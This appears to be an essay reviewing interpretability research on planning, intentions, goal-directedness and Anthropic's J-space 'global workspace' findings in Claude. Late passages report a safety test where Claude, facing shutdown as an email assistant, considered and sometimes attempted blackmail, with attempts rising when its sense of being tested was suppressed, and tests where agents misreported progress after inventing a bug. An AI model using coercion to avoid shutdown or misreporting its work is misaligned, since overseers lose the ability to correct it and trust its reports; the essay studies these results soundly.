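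When the errors and attention weights are held fixed, one feature's direct contribution to another is its strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. The researchers draw the features and connections as a graph, remove those that have little effect on the output, and manually group features with similar meanings. In the graph for the couplet, features at the word "it" respond to the sound of the rhyme. These activate the features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, which activate features for saying "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

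The graph describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. The researchers test it by changing features in the original model. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", for example, the graph showed "Dallas" leading to "Texas", and "Texas" helping to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated the ones for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

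### Changing the planned word

For the couplet, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and strengthened one for "green", which they had found in another poem. They tried this at one position after another, and it affected the final word only when they did it at the line break.

The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped activate features that usually precede comparisons such as "like a", which made "like" more probable in the middle of the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the wording there changed to suit "habit" instead.

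They then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began with a line about the moon's "gentle light", and Claude's second line ended in "peaceful night" without injection. Injecting "green" changed that line to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the paper's examples of a successful "rabbit" injection ends in "hare". This is only one line, but it suggests that the feature represented something about the animal as well as the word.

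Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their case studies from the successes. They found planned words in only about half of the poems. In the other half, the transcoder may have missed them, or the model may not have planned. The method also doesn't explain why attention heads later in the line attend to the line break, which they must do for the planned word to have any effect.

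Results from other models are mixed. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. Linear probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But activation patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a strict standard, under which a model plans only if some representation helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models met this standard in simple cases, as when features for "accountant" caused a model to write "an" instead of "a" before that word. With couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. *What's the plan?* is more positive, reporting that steering could change the rhyme, or the answer to a question,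 in many models.

These findings may be compatible. Steering shows that a model can use information about the rhyme when researchers insert it, while patching comes closer to testing whether the model normally relies on that information.

### A prediction or a plan?

The philosopher Iwan Williams has asked whether states like the "rabbit" features are intentions. In *Iwan Williams*, an AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview about his preprint on the subject, he contrasts believing that there is beer in the fridge with intending to put some there. If the fridge is empty, someone with the belief is wrong and should revise it, while someone with the intention should add beer. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

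It is harder to tell a prediction from a plan in a language model than in most systems. A weather forecast doesn't affect the weather, but a language model's predictions about the next word determine which word it writes. A state that makes "rabbit" more probable therefore both forecasts the word and helps to produce it.

The question gets harder if the model is only processing the same couplet from a book, as it does in training. In an ordinary transformer, the activations at a position depend only on the text up to that position. If the text is identical up to the line break, the "rabbit" features will be exactly as active when the next line is already printed as when the model is about to write it. So if the state is an expectation in one case and an intention in the other, the difference must come from what the rest of the system does next. Williams similarly points out that a model isn't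 producing text while it processes a prompt, so these states may only describe something at that stage.

In a chat, special markers show whose turn it is, so a model could represent its own upcoming words differently from the user's. Researchers could put the first line once in Claude's turn and once in the user's, and check whether the "rabbit" features have the same effects in both.

The "green" feature that is active at the line break also responds to the word "green" in many kinds of text, even when the word is misspelled, so not every activation of it can be a plan to write "green". If its activation at the line break is part of a plan, that is because of how later positions use it.

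One can also test for intention through behaviour. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a definition from Ward and colleagues: a system intended an outcome if it changes its behaviour when that outcome is already guaranteed. For example, a model might tell a user who reports a heart attack to call an ambulance. If its advice changes once the user says an ambulance is on its way, then by this definition it intended the user to call one. For the couplet, one could tell the model that an editor will replace the last word with a suitable rhyme, and see whether the line still leads up to a rabbit.

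### Williams's five criteria

Williams relies heavily on Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action who argued that an intention isn't just a strong desire. As *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) summarises the difference, we weigh desires against one another, but an intention settles what we will do, resists reconsideration and constrains our other plans. Someone can want both to eat a cake and to lose weight, but if she intends to eat the cake, she has made up her mind.

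Williams looks for five properties in features like the ones for "rabbit" and in function vectors: directive function, reach in time, abstraction, commitment and a place in wider planning.

Function vectors come from experiments in which a model works out a task from examples. After "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a good model will continue with "down". Todd and colleagues found internal states that carry such tasks. As Friedman and Duede explain, the researchers first identify the attention heads that matter most for success. They average each head's output over many examples of the task, and add up the averages:

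*v* = *ā*₁ + *ā*₂ + … + *ā*ₙ

Here *ā*₁ is the average output of the first head, and so on for *n* heads. If researchers add the vector for opposites while the model processes the single word "common", with no examples, the model answers "rare". Other vectors make it translate English into Spanish or give a country's capital. The state that Agarwal copied from a prompt about the language of Japan seems similar, since that state carried "language of" without a country.

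Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude that they think can be understood as function vectors. They asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. Claude then gave a suitable synonym in each language, but only when the synonym features were about four times as strong as in an ordinary prompt.

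Williams is fairly positive about *directive function*, since both kinds of state help bring about the outputs they specify. He is less sure that they have a function in the richer sense, which requires a history of selection. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text that people have written, so training can favour states for helping with prediction but not for steering what the model writes. Later training that has the model write answers and rewards the good ones could favour states for steering. Some models may therefore have directive states in the richer sense, while others have only states that happen to steer their output.

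The evidence for *reach in time* and *abstraction* is also fairly good. According to Friedman and Duede, Williams finds evidence of states that concern outputs at least ten tokens ahead. That is further than the next word, though modest compared with a person's intention to retire in thirty years. The vector for opposites is abstract because it leaves open which word to give, just as an intention to get a well-paid job leaves open which job.

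The evidence for *planning* is strongest in the couplet. People who intend to do something look for the means to do it, so someone who intends to go on holiday will at some point intend to buy a ticket. In Claude, the features for the sound of the rhyme activated words that had that sound, and "rabbit" then activated suitable wording that could lead up to it. The research on function vectors wasn't designed to look for such relations between means and ends.

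Williams thinks both kinds of state do worst on *commitment*. "Rabbit" and "habit" were active together at the line break, and both influenced the words that followed, although the line could end in only one of them. Williams calls this biasing an outcome rather than committing to it. He adds that chatbots usually choose each word partly at random from the probable ones, so the same poem may end differently on another run.

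The model seems to lack a step that rules out the alternatives, and this is probably a bigger problem than the randomness. Lindsey and colleagues produced the original couplet by always taking the most probable word, which gives the same line every time, and "habit" was still active. A person whose choices were partly random could also commit to whichever option came up.

Friedman and Duede object that people keep alternatives open too. Someone might choose a restaurant partly because there is another one next door in case it is full, and this doesn't show that she hasn't decided where to eat. One of Lindsey and colleagues' results looks a little like this fallback, since suppressing "rabbit" made the line end with "habit" instead. But the same thing would happen if the two words were competing and the researchers had weakened the stronger one. The second restaurant only matters if she can't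 eat at the first, so the comparison would need evidence that "habit" has little effect on the ending as long as "rabbit" is available.

Williams also counts stability over time as part of commitment. The activations at the line break are stable because they can't change once the model has computed them. Later positions can ignore them but not revise them. This differs from the stability Bratman describes, in which people could reconsider their intentions but usually don't without a good reason.

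Researchers could test for this kind of inertia by writing the first half of the second line themselves. If their words made "rabbit" absurd, a sensible planner would drop it. If their words suited "habit" only slightly better, a committed planner would probably stay with "rabbit", while a system that compared the options again at every word would switch.

Williams describes his overall result as "mixed" in the abstract of his preprint on PhilPeople, and he suspects that there may be no clean answer to whether models have intentions. That seems sensible, since a state with four of the five properties would explain much of what a model does whether or not we called it an intention.

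If these are intentions, they are also very small ones. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner give the example of a professor who intends to teach her students something and, as part of that, to explain one objection to utilitarianism. They thought language models probably lacked sustained, nested intentions like these. Their doubt may be out of date, since they wrote before models commonly worked as agents on long tasks, but planning a rhyme one line ahead doesn't show that models have such intentions.

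### From intentions to desires

Intentions usually serve desires. If we ask why someone bought a ticket, we expect to hear what she wanted from the trip. It is unclear what desire would play that role when a language model plans the rhyme in a couplet.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that nearly every theory explains belief and desire by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. For language models, they regard only the dispositions as an open question, specifically whether the outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting some goal. This matters for representationalists as well as interpretationists, because a representation of an outcome is a desire for it only if it tends to make the system bring that outcome about.

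Goldstein and Levinstein say that the behaviour of models in games looks like the rich planning that belief and desire require, but they consider this evidence suggestive rather than decisive. They also say that questions about representation mainly concern the network, while questions about action mainly concern the chatbot built on top of it. Whether a chatbot's goals belong to the Assistant character is a further problem.

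The "rabbit" features clearly influence what Claude does. But a desire, like the hunger of Bennett's animal, usually affects behavior in many situations and through different means. No experiment on the couplet tested for this pattern.

Cappelen and Dever argue that language models have desires. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Cappelen and Dever infer this directly from the models' ability to answer questions and make suggestions. Friedman and Duede describe another part of Cappelen and Dever's case, which uses Schroeder's list of eight marks of desire. A system needs to have enough of these marks, but not all eight.

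Five of the marks concern how a system treats something it desires. The system tends to do what it believes will bring the thing about, take pleasure when the thing seems to happen, believe that the thing is good, attend to reasons for it, and notice information that bears on it. The other three are that systems usually desire what is good, what they need to survive and reproduce, and pleasure rather than pain.

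Suppose a user asks a model working as a programming agent to make some failing tests pass. The model edits the code, reads the error messages closely and explains why a change should help, so it seems to have some of the marks. There is much less reason to think it takes pleasure in a passing test, and it doesn't reproduce. Such a list allows a creature with an unfamiliar kind of mind to qualify, but someone has to decide how many marks are enough and whether some count for more than others. The first mark, acting to bring something about, surely counts for a lot, and it is the one that Goldstein and Levinstein think remains open.

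Friedman and Duede suggest that researchers could look inside a model for some of these marks, such as a representation of an outcome as good, though here too they would want behavioural evidence.

### Four things called a goal

People use "goal" for at least four different things:

- **The training objective** is what training improves. For a chatbot this is first the accuracy of its predictions of text, and then usually some measure of how good its answers are.
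- **The instruction** is what the prompt asks for, such as a rhyming couplet.
- **An internal state that steers action** may be what the "rabbit" features are.
- **A pattern in behaviour** is the outcome that a system's actions tend to produce, whatever is going on inside it.

In the poem about moonlight, the injected state conflicted with the instruction to rhyme and with Claude's training, which had presumably made it good at rhyming. The state pushed Claude towards "green", and Claude wrote a sensible line that led up to that word but didn't rhyme with "light". Someone who saw only a collection of such poems might conclude that the model was fond of the word "green".

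A person trying to rhyme who had the word "green" stuck in her head would normally notice that it didn't fit and look for another. Claude built the line around the injected word even though it didn't rhyme. If Claude was aiming to rhyme, that aim seems to have influenced its choice of word, but Claude doesn't seem to have then checked that the word rhymed. Alternatively, the injection may have been strong enough to overwhelm a check that would normally work.

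### Measuring goal-directedness

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared instructions with behaviour. A model can fail to do what it was asked because it isn't able to, so they measured how far models used the abilities they had. Their score is

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

where *R* is how well the model did on average, *R*₀ is how well it would have done by acting at random, and *R*\* is how well it should have done if it had made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full goal-directedness and 0 means no better than random.

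In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by about 10%, so a careful model would average several measurements of each block. To find out how well the model *could* measure, the researchers separately asked it only to estimate a block's height.

Suppose there are three blocks, 6, 7 and 9 cm tall. A random pair gives a tower of 14.7 cm on average, and the best pair gives 16 cm. If the model would be expected to average 15.7 cm given its measuring errors, but it averages 15.2 cm, its score is about 0.5.

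Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, running each combination of task and number of blocks 30 times. Most models scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best. They seemed to fall slightly short on two of the four main tasks, but the difference was within the margin of error. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only somewhat.

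The paper suggests that these models were not very motivated, but they may have lacked the ability to combine several steps, which testing each step separately would miss. The score also takes the goal from the instruction, so a model would score low whether it was pursuing a different goal or none at all.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also examined internal states. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family as gpt-oss-120b. The model received a map of a grid with walls and had to reach a marked square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The researchers compared each move with the best available one.

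The model made more mistakes on larger and more crowded grids. Rotating a grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start with the destination made no significant difference. This is some evidence that the model was navigating towards the destination and didn't just have a habit such as moving right.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key, opened the door and reached the square in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of all moves weren't optimal, but 75% of those went towards the key. In another grid with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. A model unaffected by the key would presumably have taken that route about half the time.

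Here the model was instructed to reach the square, but it also showed a slight tendency to collect keys, even though nobody had tampered with it. Training may explain this, because keys in stories and games are usually worth collecting. The tendency may have come from a mistaken belief that the model would need a key, rather than from a desire for one. In that case, telling it clearly that there were no doors should remove the tendency. If the tendency remained, a desire-like state would become more plausible.

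Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the destination, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. The activations contained more information about the layout and later moves before the model reasoned in words about its move, and more about the next move afterwards.

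This is good evidence that the model keeps track of where the destination is, but keeping track of a location is closer to having a belief than a goal. The model would need the same information if it were told to avoid that square. To look for a goal, researchers could give the model the same grid with both instructions, find activations that differ while the map stays the same, and copy them from one run to the other. If the model then headed for a square it had been told to avoid, found its way around new walls, and fetched a key when a door blocked its path, the copied state would be doing much of what we expect a goal to do.

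## Claude's J-space: thoughts, or words the model is ready to say?

Researchers have to decide in advance what to look for when they search a model for a map square, a truth value or a planned rhyme. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic describe a method that starts from the model's vocabulary instead. They looked for internal states that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. In one test, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". The copy contained no arithmetic, but in the middle of the word "crookedly", the method picked out "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones.

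The team describes such states as thoughts and compares the whole collection to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious access in the human brain. A more modest description is that these are words the model is ready to say. To choose between the descriptions, we need to know which findings the method guarantees and which could have turned out otherwise.

### The Jacobian lens

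The method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. In this case, each entry is the rate at which one number in the last layer of the residual stream changes when one number in an earlier layer increases slightly. Gurnee and colleagues calculated these tables for a thousand ordinary texts, each 128 tokens long, and averaged them:

*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(last, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

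Here *h*(*l*, *t*) is the list of numbers at layer *l* and position *t*, and *t*′ is either *t* or any later position. The average covers all the texts and all such pairs of positions.

To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by *J*(*l*), which estimates what it would contribute to the last layer. They then use the model's own final table, *W*, to turn the result into a score for each token:

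scores = *W* × norm(*J*(*l*) × *h*(*l*, *t*))

where "norm" is the rescaling that the model normally does before this step. The tokens with the highest scores are the readout. Each row of *W* × *J*(*l*) is a direction for one token, so every layer has a direction for "spider", one for "orange", and so on through the vocabulary.

If raising some activation by 0.01 raises the score of "spider" by 0.03 in one text and 0.01 in another, and lowers it by 0.01 in a third, the rates are 3, 1 and −1, and their average is 1. Averaging is meant to remove effects that depend on the context. A state for France might favour "Paris" in a question about capitals and "euro" in one about money, but across a thousand unrelated texts these effects should mostly average out and leave a tendency towards "France".

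An older method, the logit lens, applies *W* directly to the middle layers, as if *J*(*l*) changed nothing. It works fairly well in late layers but gives mostly word fragments in earlier ones. The J-lens is better at finding intermediate steps that a model must have computed, even when the researchers average over only ten texts. It still produces noise in about the first third of the network, and people can't make sense of some readouts from later layers.

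### From directions to a "space"

The J-space is the set of activations that one can build by adding a few of these directions, each with a positive strength. The limit to a few is essential because a vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has numbers, so there are many ways to write the same activation as a sum of J-lens directions, much as there were many possible lists of autoencoder features.

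Suppose a model has only two activations and three J-lens directions, 120 degrees apart. If we allow one direction at a time, the J-space is three lines running out from the centre. If we allow two, it is the whole plane, so nothing lies outside it. Gurnee and colleagues admit that their limit on the number of directions is somewhat arbitrary. They usually allow at most 25, because about that many seem to be active at once, but they used 16 in one experiment and removed 10 in another. By "outside the J-space", they mean the part of an activation left over after a search for the best combination of the allowed number of directions.

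### What the method guarantees

A J-lens direction is defined as one that tends to make the model say a certain word, so it is not a discovery that the model can verbalise these states. Some of the experiments on what the model reports add only a little to the definition.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high in the readout just before the answer, and when they replaced the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction, Claude said "Rugby". To test whether the J-space mattered more than other activations, they also built a second direction for each concept. They recorded the activations just before Claude answered a request to talk about the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Only 6 to 7% of the variance of such a direction lay in the J-space. But swapping that part put the new word among the model's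 five most probable answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest at the same strength did so in 5%.

The researchers had divided each direction into a part that favours saying particular words and a remainder, so we should expect the remainder to be worse at making the model say them. But the result also shows that nearly everything the model encodes about a concept has little effect on whether the model names that concept, which the definition of the two parts alone doesn't guarantee.

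The copying experiments are further from the definition. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence about the painting, "orange" appeared in the readout, along with words such as "thinking" and "imagery". The target concepts almost never appeared without an instruction. They appeared more often when Claude was told to ignore them, though less often than when it was told to think about them. Similarly, people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of it.

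This may be weak evidence of control, because in some versions just mentioning a concept brought it into the readout almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. The arithmetic is more convincing because the prompt mentioned neither nine nor seven, so the model must have computed them while writing about something else.

### Reasoning with words that never appear

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, though "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Researchers used the J-lens to find "spider" in the middle layers. When they swapped it for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A similar swap changed the end of a couplet from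 "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned word affected the word before it, as "rabbit" had in the earlier work on rhymes.

The definition doesn't guarantee this, because the state that tends to make a model say "spider" could be different from the one that later layers use to look up the number of legs.

However, the "spider" direction might contain a little of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would just change the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by also swapping the answers themselves and comparing the layers at which the two kinds of swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept worked about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had the answer.

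The researchers also found directions for the intermediate concepts without the J-lens, by averaging activations over different prompts that implied the same concept. The part of each direction that lay in the J-space accounted for roughly 10 to 15% of its variance, but swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. The model's output was a different word from the swapped concept, so the J-space's definition explains much less of the contrast between the two parts.

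*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses from outside researchers whom Anthropic invited to comment on the work. Neel Nanda, who criticised Cammarata's claims about single-meaning neurons, is persuaded that models have what he calls a cognitive space or working memory. He reports that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, which matters because outsiders can't examine Claude's activations. His results didn't match the original entirely. For some questions, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, as one would expect if the two shared a direction, such as a general "Frenchness" common to France and Paris.

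Nanda also suggests why states that help a model reason should resemble states that help it produce words. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball, Chicago and other facts immediately, before later text determines which of them are needed. Storing "basketball" in the same form for every player lets many later computations use it. One of those computations is producing the word itself, so a state's effect on the output roughly indicates where the concept is stored. On this account, the J-lens finds an approximation of the model's working memory and misses any concept without a single-token name.

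One experiment tested whether many computations use the same state. Replacing "France" with "China" in that state changed Claude's answers about the capital, language and continent to those for China. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, equivalent swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked most often for countries and least often for numbers. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or represent them along directions that don't match the number words.

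### Spanish, French and the limits of the J-space

In another experiment, Claude read a Spanish passage that never named its language. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations over the question that followed. When asked to name the language, Claude said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, Claude gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish. It could also still tell that someone had inserted a French sentence. The pattern held across eight passages.

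"Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks, but affected only some of them. So the J-lens, like a probe, can pick up information that the model isn't using. The swap covered only the question, so when Claude continued the passage, attention heads could still get the language from the unaltered text. They could also have done this when Claude named the language, but apparently didn't.

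Claude can keep track of line length without that information entering the J-space at all. A model has to track how many characters it has written to continue a text with lines of a fixed width. Claude did this well, though no number words appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked how long a line was, number words appeared and Claude answered "46". Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65" but didn't move the line breaks. The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence than they seem, because swapping two directions that are hardly active does almost nothing. The absence of number words while Claude was evidently using the count is better evidence.

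Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the J-space more generally. At each position, over a range of layers, they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions, except those for words among the model's ten most probable next tokens. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, overstates this as deleting the J-space entirely.

At the heaviest setting, accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero. Claude could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and extract answers from a passage about as well as before. It did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at summarising, translating, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when Claude could write out its working, presumably because it could then keep the intermediate steps in the text.

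The researchers interpret this as a division between flexible and automatic processing. But most of the tasks that were largely unaffected let the model choose from a few options or copy from a text, while most of those it did worse on required it to come up with its own words. Since the removed directions favour particular words, some of the damage may be to finding words rather than to reasoning. Making the two-step questions multiple-choice would help to separate these explanations.

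The claim that suppressing the J-space spares automatic processing also risks being circular. Gurnee and colleagues say that one could define a process as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, and that they can't predict in advance which tasks will need it. Under that definition, the claim would be true whatever the experiments showed. Testing it requires an independent measure of automaticity, such as how common a task is in the training data.

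### How many words, and how many ideas?

The J-space accounts for a small part of the activity in the residual stream. About 25 J-lens directions are typically active at once in the layers where the readouts make sense, and they explain at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions would.

Twenty-five directions don't correspond to 25 separate ideas, because related words appear together. After Claude had read only the word "shark", its readout included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". When Claude read a list of 80 words from one category, nearly all of them were present after it had read only the first few. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had read were present at any time, or one or two in a single layer. When the category changed, the old words quickly disappeared.

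The word "whale" in a readout may be one of many that together stand for sea animals, or animals in general, so its presence does not show that the model was considering a whale.

### Does "thought" add anything?

If a thought is just a concept that affects reasoning without appearing in the output, "spider" is a thought. Calling it one then implies that the concept affects the model's reasoning, as well as that the model is ready to say the word, and the swaps support this. But a list of active concepts doesn't make a complete proposition, as Chalmers's example of *kill* and *humans* showed. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how these concepts fit together.

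A list of words also doesn't show what attitude the model takes toward what they describe. In a safety test, Claude played an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. "Leverage" and "blackmail" appeared in the readout as Claude read the emails, and "threatening" and "murder" appeared just before its reply. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that the model was considering coercion. But a reader who recognised the plot of a thriller might have the same words in mind without considering coercing anyone.

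"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which Claude said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180. The state influenced a decision roughly as a belief that the situation was staged would, which is better evidence about Claude's attitude than the words alone.

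If models reason with words they are disposed to say, changing what a model *would* say if interrupted should also change what it does when nobody interrupts. The researchers interrupted unfinished tasks with questions, such as what the most honest thing to do would be, and trained Haiku 4.5 only on its answers. They then tested it without interruptions on cases where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but made no difference to the model without this training. On a second set of tests, the same kind of removal undid only part of the improvement.

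### Does "workspace"?

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, which holds that the brain consists largely of specialised systems that work in parallel without our awareness. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity, which makes it available to all the other systems at once. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the version of the theory that inspired much of Anthropic's work.

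This gives "workspace" more content than "thought", because a collection of useful states need not work like that. In their commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, separate three claims of increasing strength:

- Some representations are available for report, control and reasoning.
- These representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that determine what enters it and what effects it has.
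- The stream is a workspace as the theory describes it, connecting specialised modules and broadcasting the same information to all of them.

Butlin and colleagues think the evidence for the first claim is strong, but they are not yet convinced of the second. One group of states might help with arithmetic and another with creative writing, through separate mechanisms, and the J-lens would find both as long as both also made certain words more likely.

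The best evidence for shared machinery comes from the weights. In the middle layers, the feed-forward parts amplify J-lens directions about ten times as strongly as random ones. Some attention heads also seem to specialise in copying these directions from one position to another. When the researchers switched off the top 1% of these heads, the contents of the J-space changed considerably, but Claude's most probable next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they switched off randomly chosen heads.

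Butlin and colleagues reply that we should expect a method based on effects on the output to find influential directions. The copying results are also averages, so the heads might carry only parts of the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no account of how anything gets *into* the J-space. The third claim has even less support, since no experiment has found separate modules for a workspace to connect.

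Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding a landmark. They see close parallels between the J-space and the brain's workspace in their small capacity, broad connections and separation of deliberate reasoning from routine processing. But they point out that loops of activity sustain the brain's workspace, whereas information in a transformer passes through the layers only once for each token. Successive layers may partly make up for this, and so may feeding the model's output back in as input.

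Dehaene and Naccache also asked for evidence of ignition. When someone sees an image that is strong enough to pass a threshold, the brain activity it causes suddenly spreads and sustains itself, rather than growing in proportion to the image's strength. An image right at the threshold triggers ignition only some of the time. They wrote at first that the paper hadn't shown this.

The Anthropic team then blended the lists of numbers that represent two countries' names at Claude's first layer. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they stayed close to the activations for one country or the other, and switched abruptly between the two as the proportions changed.

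The parallel is real but not specific to the J-space. The activations as a whole switched in much the same way, though the switch became sharp slightly sooner in the J-space. Any network that has to identify which country a sentence mentions might do this, with or without a workspace. A closer test is whether a concept already in the J-space keeps another one out. There is some evidence that it does, since Claude had trouble doing a multi-step sum while holding another concept in mind, but it could hold two simple concepts at once.

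### Does "conscious access"?

The term "conscious access" comes from a distinction Ned Block drew in 1995 between having an experience and having access to information. Information is access conscious if it is available for reasoning and for the rational control of speech and action. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on experience and use the term only in this functional sense, so it is mostly another name for the properties they had already tested and adds no further claim about Claude.

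Psychological research on what people can and can't do without awareness suggests further experiments. For instance, people can produce a word they have just seen too briefly to notice, but find it hard to avoid such a word on request. Following a suggestion from Dehaene and Naccache, the Anthropic team gave a model a passage about croissants and the Louvre, and asked it in some trials to name the country and in others to name a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the earlier part of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country.

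This result is one of the more impressive ones because the model needed a direction for saying "France" in order to avoid saying it. In another test, the first word of a list determined the last. Dehaene and Naccache report preliminary results that suppressing the J-space made it harder for the model to supply the last word when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent. Working memory could be a simpler explanation for both findings. Nanda prefers this kind of explanation and doesn't think the comparison with a global workspace is the important part.

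### Inserting a concept and asking about it

If the J-space holds what a model can report, we might learn about it by asking the model. In 2025, Jack Lindsey, who supervised the J-space research, published experiments in which he inserted a concept into a model's activations and asked the model to report it. In the new paper's variant, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone may have implanted a thought and asked what, if anything, it detected. When they inserted the direction for "lightning" while Claude was reading this prompt, it reported a thought about lightning. Across 100 concepts, Claude named the right one in most trials, and it didn't write the word earlier in its reply.

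Such a report depends on an internal state, and the model can't have worked it out from the text. Introspection should meet both of these conditions. But in this version the researchers wrote the beginning of the reply, including the claim to have detected a thought, so Claude only had to name the thought. With nothing inserted, its most likely answer was "elephant". That could be a guess, but "elephant" was high in the readout while Claude was reading the prompt, so in a sense the answer was accurate.

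To test whether a model *notices* an inserted concept, researchers have to let it answer that it detects nothing, and count how often it claims to detect something when nothing was inserted. The model should also be able to tell an inserted concept from one it has just read about. As a further control, researchers could insert "lightning" and ask the model to name any word. If it says "lightning" as often as when asked about its thoughts, the insertion has made the word easier to say, and its answer about its thoughts is no further evidence that it noticed the concept.

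I think introspection also requires the model to represent the state as its own, and I don't see how naming a concept could show that it does. In an experiment that bears on this indirectly, suppressing the J-space made Claude's descriptions of its own stream of consciousness flat and mechanical. It had the same effect on Claude's descriptions of what an imagined person was feeling, so the J-space seems to supply language about experience in general rather than give the model special access to its own states.

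Even if a model can report some of its states, it may not know how it uses them. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier work from the same group in which a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. People often make similar mistakes about themselves.

### The Assistant's reactions

The J-space already exists in a model trained only to predict text, before further training turns it into the Assistant called Claude. That later training changes what appears in the J-space. In one comparison, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain has gone. At the word "is" in the user's message, the trained Assistant's readout contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING", while the original model's contained "pain", "now" and "feels". When the dose was a normal 1,000 mg, the Assistant's readout contained "safe"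 instead.

Both models gave similar replies, and words like these appeared in both readouts once the reply began. In the trained model, they also appeared earlier, while it was still reading the prompt. The same thing happened in nine prompts in which a user mentioned a bereavement in passing. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that training gives the J-space the Assistant's point of view. A more cautious reading is that a trained Assistant never has to predict the user's next word, so it can prepare its answer early.

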